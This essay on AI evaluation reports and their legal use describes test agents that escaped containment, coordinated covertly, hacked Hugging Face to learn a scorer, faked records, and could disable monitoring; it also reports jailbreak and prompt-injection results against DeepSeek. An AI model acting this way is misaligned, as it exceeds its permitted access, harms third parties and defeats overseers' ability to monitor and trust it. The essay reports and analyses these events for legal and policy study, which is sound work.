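The AI Security Institute's May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, also used a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and with an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI did not know whether the two models were the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and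 the newest models completed nearly all of those. AISI had to limit how much text each model could process to get a measurable result.

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's figures support the benchmark claim for the original version of Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because the harm from a release also depends on the developer's safeguards and on how many attackers have learned to use the model.

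### Ministers, regulators and the findings

In a letter to business leaders on 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026, *AI cyber threats*) reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for official warnings of attacks. They acknowledged that the government recommended the same steps against ordinary hackers. AISI's findings gave the ministers a reason to press existing advice harder without adding to it.

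Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to companies it supervises as operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited and linked to AISI's evaluation to describe the threat. She told operators to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them in line with their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would contact them to check progress. She expected them to follow the framework and advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

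The letter could still have legal consequences. Under regulations from 2018, operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures that take account of the state of the art and the threat they face, and can be fined up to £17 million if they don't. An operator that left a network weakly defended after April 2026 could hardly claim it had no reason to expect an automated attack, since its regulator had sent it the evidence. AISI's findings might therefore affect the outcome of an enforcement case even though no law mentions them.

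However, officials did not treat AISI's wording as authoritative. Black described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models, which is much milder than the ministers' phrase. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months, but AISI gave 4.7 months in its report a month later and stressed its uncertainty about the newest models. The ministers may have had a more recent internal estimate. Even so, these officials used AISI's report to support a warning they wanted to give, and they used it more loosely than lawyers applying a statute, who would quote its words exactly.

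On 15 May the FCA, which supervises financial firms' conduct, went further still in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They said the cyber abilities of current models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They did not attribute this claim to AISI, which had declined to say how the model would perform against the kind of good defences a bank should have. They wanted firms to fix security flaws faster, manage risks from suppliers and make sure directors understood the danger.

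According to a footnote, the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored it would probably have to explain why to its supervisors, so the statement has some practical authority.

AISI can take only part of the credit for that. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the governor of the Bank of England had asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, and Anthropic had agreed. Financial regulators therefore had a strong reason to act even without AISI's tests.

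The effect on developers is harder to see. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model, so AISI's published results cannot have prompted that decision. Private feedback may matter more. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. Developers have good reason to welcome such findings because they can fix the problems before attackers exploit them.

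AISI's official status seems to have been one reason officials cited it. AISI calculated that METR's data implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to AISI's own figure for hacking, but neither Black nor the ministers mentioned METR. They also could not easily have relied on Anthropic alone, which has a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful. Kendall and Jarvis presented AISI's assessment as "independently verified" and as the government's own. A minister can repeat such a finding without seeming to advertise for a company. But AISI had also produced evidence that METR had not, a complete attack on a simulated network, which gave officials another reason to cite it.

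### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

CAISI published its best-known report, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with the company. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI that July to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also calculated that one American model cost 35 percent less for similar performance.

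The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using American frontier models. When testers applied a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

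Some of these comparisons have weaknesses. "Twelve times" and "four times" are ratios, so a reader also needs the underlying rates to judge how often a user would encounter the problem. The cost figure was already out of date when CAISI published it, because DeepSeek had released a new model and cut its prices by more than half the day before. CAISI did not include open models from other countries, which would have helped show whether the security problems were specific to DeepSeek. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected that CAISI's language suggested spyware or a hidden back door in DeepSeek's weights, although CAISI had found neither.

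The jailbreak result is better supported. In January 2025, eight months before CAISI published, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Anyone who wanted to know whether the model resisted misuse could already have learned the answer from a private company.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that the report demonstrated why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, which is no basis for judging French or Canadian ones. Such a statement attracts attention because it comes from a cabinet member, and readers who remember only the headline will attribute to CAISI a claim its tests could not support.

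CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model to be the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American systems.

Governments did not need these reports to ban DeepSeek. Texas and Australia had barred it from official devices by early February 2025, mainly because they feared that users' data would reach the Chinese state. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Congress defined the banned products by their maker, so a better score on a jailbreak test would not exempt DeepSeek. CAISI's findings did not determine what these measures covered, though they may have made the measures easier to defend.

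CAISI's methods are more likely than its verdicts to enter procurement. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that White House budget officials already require federal agencies to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, and to avoid contracts that would prevent such testing. Agencies therefore need tests, but the rules don't specify CAISI's. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, by contributing ways to measure performance and guidelines for tests before deployment (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). If an agency wrote one of those tests into a contract, the supplier would have to pass it.

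### Tests in place of standards

In their essay *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2026), Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials describe AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. In other industries, evaluators check a product against an already agreed standard, but in AI the test tends to come first and take the standard's place.

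Standards bodies give outsiders a reason to accept their results by consulting experts, balancing competing interests, voting or seeking consensus, and answering objections. Abdu and Jacobs say that AI evaluators usually do none of this, and often work alone with little concern for conflicts of interest. Because there is no agreement on which tests count, a company can also pick the ones that suit it. Decisions about whose safety matters and how much harm is tolerable then look like technical details.

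CAISI's DeepSeek report fits this criticism well. CAISI, which has "Standards" in its name, chose the rival models and decided to cover political narratives in the same report as hacking and price. The Commerce Secretary then used the scores to advise people on which country's AI to trust. AISI's work on Mythos fits less well. Whether a model took over a simulated network is a fairly concrete question, and AISI explicitly refused to extend the answer to well-defended companies, though the financial authorities then did so themselves.

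Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to make sure that real standards come before evaluations, with experts in the relevant harms and affected people taking part. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because that could give evaluations even more unearned authority. But standards can take years, as the EU's delayed AI standards show, while AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks. A government that waited for an agreed standard would have had no test results to give essential services that April. It could still use the time between models to consult the public on its choice of tests, and publish in advance which results would lead it to act.

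### When the findings are unwelcome

AISI's Mythos reports didn't particularly displease anyone. They supported Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous for general release, and gave ministers evidence for a cyber security campaign while Parliament was considering a bill on the subject. The DeepSeek report must have displeased DeepSeek, but it pleased the government that ordered it. Neither case shows much about whether an institute can publish against the wishes of the people it depends on.

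In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May officials made CAISI take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

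Five months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the body, by then renamed to include the words "Super Intelligence", still was not publishing research and had no permanent leader. Former officials said the administration had asked the body's staff to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped.

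The people who spoke to reporters in June described a struggle over which part of the government should control evaluation, and no source describes officials suppressing a particular finding because they disliked it. Security agencies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details of hacking tests secret. But the administration promoted the DeepSeek report, a comparison that American companies won, and stopped publishing reports once the urgent question was how dangerous American models were. Without published reports, the public cannot tell whether CAISI tested a given model and was satisfied, tested it and was alarmed, or never tested it.

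CAISI's official status also gave its findings little authority inside the government, even in the Commerce Department, which it is part of. In 2026 the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, one of the strongest actions any government had taken against a developer. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head was briefed on the model's abilities, but the decision resulted from a contest among the president's advisers.

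Funding and legal status explain part of the difference between the two institutes. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts part of a loan in addition to CAISI's regular $10 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing role into law. This would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but would not by itself oblige anyone to follow its findings.

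AISI's advantage comes more from its connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the NCSC, whose advice regulators already expect companies to follow. But these connections depend on ministers' goodwill, and no statute protects AISI either. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British government has signed partnership agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so AISI might have to report a serious fault in a model that ministers are promoting or planning to use.

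## The Hugging Face incident reports as evidence in court

In August 2026 OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Unlike the British and American test reports, which mostly reached officials who wanted to give advice, these reached officials who wanted to sue. The reports were not binding, but by November California had sued OpenAI, relying partly on what the company had written about itself.

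The incident began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran many copies as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of help with the test. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

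### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a joint analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the period it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

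*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but their analysis used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

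They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI chose or agreed to supply. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text. They kept the right to tell readers whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it had not, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the records, always in what looked like small experiments.

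OpenAI traced the behaviour back further, to May, more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reported. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI described the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

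The joint report leaves open most of what a court would want to know. Its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. This criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps they had found. But OpenAI chose the dates and had the final say on which non-public facts the researchers could publish.

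### The official inquiries

State officials acted before either report appeared. At the start of August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and other laws, "based on facts already in the public record". Many of those facts must have come from OpenAI's own disclosure two weeks earlier. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August.

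Some officials were careless with the facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, although the main model was still in internal testing. The mistake does little harm in a press release, but it could matter a great deal in court because the law on selling a dangerous product differs from the law on running a dangerous test.

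The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating the industry. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) describes this inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face incident and warns that such investigations can take years. But Axios reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If so, the incident may have widened the inquiry but did not prompt it.

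California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. Bonta had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A breach of that agreement would be easier to turn into a legal claim than a breach of commitments made in a blog post.

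### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* cites two laws in its caption. One, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The other, a section of the Civil Code, allows public officials to ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

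Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported those cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

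The complaint uses several of OpenAI's publications as evidence against the company. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its November research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint gives a figure of about 700 agents, which matches the count by Wijk and colleagues, its likely source.

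Bonta also alleges in the complaint's introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He doesn't name a policy there. He instead describes assurances that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) strong enough to contain them.

Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The case could still rely on it, because a breach of almost any other statute counts as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. But Bonta had good reasons to build the case on broader laws. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas under the UCL a judge can also order OpenAI to change how it tests. Using SB 53 would also have reopened the disputes over what OpenAI's frameworks mean.

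The state wants such an order, the profits from any unlawful conduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two companies would owe $400,000 together if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, but they could owe far more if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer. In a 2022 case about the marketing of pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting individual communications.

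OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. His statement, printed in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said that the company takes misaligned behaviour seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI also denies stonewalling the investigation and, Myrow reports, said it had briefed the office several times. No court had ruled on any of these allegations by late November 2026.

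### A promise that misleads

A company that promises to be careful makes a statement about itself, though usually not a contract with the public. Under the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices, Bonta must show that the statement was likely to deceive ordinary members of the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the statement.

A company can be sued over a statement that isn't in an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident accused Nike of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters responding to critics. California's Supreme Court held that they counted as commercial speech, so the suit could go ahead. OpenAI's posts about how it tests models look similar because they also describe the company's own conduct to potential customers.

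A precise commitment is more useful to engineers, but breaking it carries more legal risk. A court can check a claim of "constant oversight" against staff rotas and alarm logs, whereas "robust" monitoring is closer to ordinary boasting, which courts tend to excuse. A promise about the future isn't misleading just because the company later fails to keep it, so Bonta's case would be strongest if it relied on a statement about how OpenAI was running its tests at the time, or one that OpenAI repeated after its staff knew it was untrue.

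Other plaintiffs treat a safety promise as a duty the company took on. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a separate private suit, includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Broadly, someone who sets out to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but only if the carelessness increased the danger, the injured person relied on the protection, or the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed.

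### A report as warning

A company is more clearly at fault for a danger it knew about. To use a report as evidence of that knowledge, a plaintiff has to show that the warning came before the harm, that it reached people whose knowledge counts as the company's, and that it described a danger similar enough to the one that caused the harm.

OpenAI's technical report supplies much of this evidence. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after a shared service crashed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control over it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew of. It resumed its hacking tests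 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI's partial answer is that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet see the message board or understand its significance. However, a company is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work, and the 5 July findings were serious enough for OpenAI to shut the service down. OpenAI's better argument is that it responded to the danger it had found, and that the agents then used a different flaw that nobody knew about.

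An outside evaluation can serve as a warning too. Once OpenAI had METR's June findings on how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it could hardly claim to be surprised that a model would try to defeat a scorer. But the findings were an imperfect warning of the July break-in, because Sol had cheated inside a test rather than attacked another company, and a different model drove the break-in.

Knowledge also matters for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta must also show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. His office argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can reply that the public benefits from knowing what a model can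 do before its release, and that a break-in at one company is not comparable to lead paint in thousands of homes.

### Company rules and common practice

Courts often ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a voluntary document can help answer that. After a fatal collision involving a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that police training bulletins on emergency driving were relevant to whether the officer had been careless. The court reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed view of which precautions are practical. Breaking such a rule is not automatically negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

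If OpenAI had an internal policy on when to stop a test, and on-call staff did not follow it on 27 June, Bonta could use the policy in the same way. He would need its text and proof that it applied to research tests and that following it would probably have prevented the attack.

Other developers' practices are also evidence, and OpenAI's remark about "every major AI lab" is an early version of a defence based on them. In support of that defence, developers commonly switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. But removing a model's safeguards for a test doesn't show that developers also accept weak containment during the test.

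American judges have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided had they heard the weather forecasts by radio. Although most tug owners did not supply radios, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A published consensus on how to contain dangerous models would therefore hurt a developer that had ignored it and help one that had followed it, but would not guarantee that the second developer won. In August there was little consensus, and security experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

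### A finding as proof

American courts can exclude even a well-known report from evidence. They generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, because the other side cannot question whoever made them. The main exception here covers a party's own statements, so Bonta can put OpenAI's technical report before a jury as OpenAI's own words, including its chronology and its concession about early signals.

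The joint report is harder to use, because its authors are not parties to the case. Bonta could call them as witnesses or argue that OpenAI had adopted their findings. OpenAI has given him some help by writing that their assessment informed its own analysis. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company's spokesperson has since cited the independent report in its defence. But OpenAI can endorse an inquiry without accepting every finding in it, and the two reports disagree about motive.

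If the authors testified, OpenAI's lawyers would find good material for cross-examination in the report's own list of limits. The authors relied heavily on AI agents to read records that were too long for people to read, and called those agents "often-unreliable". Most of the records were missing some activity, and agents had tampered with a few. Scientists can publish a finding with such caveats and invite others to improve on it, but a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has. The count of messages should be easier to defend than conclusions about why agents acted as they did.

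Court proceedings could also test claims that the published reports don't settle. For example, the complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the evidence, and they then informed Hugging Face. Bonta pleads his facts "on information and belief", meaning he believes them but has yet to prove them.

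Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private version of their report with more than 100 extracts from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them quote thirty verbatim in the public version. Bonta could ask for the private version. He may have more trouble obtaining the work of CrowdStrike, a security company, because OpenAI wrote that such experts were assisting its lawyers, and the law protects much of what lawyers commission for a case. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

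### The suits by nonprofits and by Florida

Other plaintiffs have drawn on companies' statements in different ways. The table sets the California case beside three more.

| Plaintiff and date (2026) | Defendants | Main legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Court orders, damages, profits, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
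| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September | OpenAI | UCL, based on California's anti-hacking law | An order against unauthorised access to other people's systems |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | UCL | Court orders only |
| California, 16 November | Two OpenAI entities | UCL and public nuisance | Court orders, profits, penalties of $2,500 per violation |

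LASST was the first to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not (*Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, California Political Review, 2026). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". California's anti-hacking law applies to intentional access, so LASST has to connect the agents' actions to something OpenAI knew or intended. It argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). OpenAI's own account of May and June will therefore be central to this case too.

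LASST concedes that, as far as it knows, no agent has hacked it. This is a problem because private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court eased this rule in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which lets an organisation count resources it diverted to deal with a threat to its existing mission, but not the cost of the lawsuit. Attorney General Bonta doesn't face this obstacle because the UCL lets him sue on the public's behalf.

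The four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, rely on the companies' warnings rather than their promises. Platkin LLP's *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs use such remarks to argue that the companies know they cannot control what they are building. They also list incidents from this year, including an AI system's false report to the Philadelphia police.

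A remark about the end of the world is weak evidence that a company knew its test environment had a security flaw. The nonprofits have stronger evidence in Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale, where the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies draft such statements with lawyers, and investors can sue over false or missing information in them. Suing five companies at once also makes it harder for any of them to answer that everybody has the same problem. But a judge would struggle to write an order covering five companies and every danger of advanced AI, whereas Bonta can ask for specific changes to how one company runs its tests.

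Florida's suit predates the break-in and concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that the product was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten claims. The state pleads OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge" and nearly everything else from information and belief. This shows why published assurances attract plaintiffs. Anyone can download them, and a state can prove without a subpoena that the company made them.

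Like California, Florida wants a court to end practices it calls a nuisance. If either state won, someone would have to check whether OpenAI was obeying the order. American courts sometimes appoint an outside monitor for this and make the defendant pay. An evaluator in that role would have the power that METR lacked in August, because OpenAI would be unable to set the dates or exclude topics.

### Whether lawsuits will make companies publish less

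OpenAI's conduct up to November doesn't show it writing fewer reports, though a company that sees Bonta quote OpenAI's reports might reasonably decide to do so. OpenAI published its technical report three weeks after fifteen states told it to preserve evidence. In mid-September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Its October and November publications, both unflattering, came after California's subpoena. But all of this preceded the complaint, so OpenAI had not yet seen the state use its publications against it.

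Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the legal threat restricted what OpenAI told Bonta more than what it told the public. Companies had also been slow to disclose incidents before anyone sued over them. Reuters notes that they often waited weeks or months, and sometimes disclosed a problem only after independent researchers had found it.

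Experience in other industries gives more support to the worry. After the *Kasky* ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public, citing the case. The company settled the case in 2003, and in 2005 it published a report that named its suppliers' factories. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers who manage the response to data breaches often discourage investigators from making written recommendations and limit who may read their conclusions. As a result, the breached companies learn less from their failures, and outsiders learn even less.

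Outside evaluators can feel the same pressure before any lawyer intervenes. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some judgement calls about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit to this pressure, and it will be stronger now that a developer's opponents may use their reports in court.

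Promises and incident reports deserve different treatment. The public loses nothing of value if liability leads a company to stop claiming "constant oversight" that it doesn't provide, but everyone who might have learned from the mistake is worse off if the company leaves out of an incident report that an alarm went off on 27 June. Leaving it out would not necessarily protect the company, because a plaintiff can still use logs and witnesses to prove that the alarm went off. California law also gives companies some protection when they disclose repairs, since plaintiffs generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove earlier negligence.

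Congress has gone further for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board has legal power to obtain evidence when it investigates plane crashes, and federal law bars people from using its accident reports in suits for damages. Victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would remove one reason for companies to leave things out of their reports, but only if officials could also compel the investigation. If legislators only shielded voluntary reports, a company could still choose which dates and questions to cover, as OpenAI did in August, and keep its opponents in court from using even what it chose to reveal.

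## Audit laws and state-set standards in the United States

OpenAI set the dates of the August inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and helped choose its questions. A law that requires regular audits can take those choices away from a developer, but the auditor still needs criteria for what the developer should have done. An accountant checks a company's books against standards that an independent board wrote, whereas someone auditing an AI developer may find detailed criteria only in the developer's own safety framework.

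### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 80 percent correctly. A model scores 74 percent, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The developer would pass an audit of compliance if its staff asked all 200 questions, marked the answers honestly and tested the same version they released. It might well fail an audit of adequacy, in which the auditor would ask why the limit is 80 percent and whether a written quiz can show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

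Compliance audits are easier to carry out and defend because the auditor doesn't have to judge how much risk is acceptable. An auditor with access to staff and records could have established whether OpenAI estimated the probability of harm from loss of control before it released GPT-6 Astra, while outsiders could only guess. But these audits still involve interpretation. To decide whether OpenAI had complied when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose between OpenAI's and the Midas Project's readings of the company's misalignment clause.

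The larger weakness is that a developer can pass such an audit by promising very little. The audit that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 had this weakness. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 goes further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that licensed auditors would examine each large developer twice a year and assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate and whether it had complied with the law.

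### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of these companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from January 2028 each large developer must have an independent audit every year. The law covers roughly the same companies as SB 53 and also requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 does.

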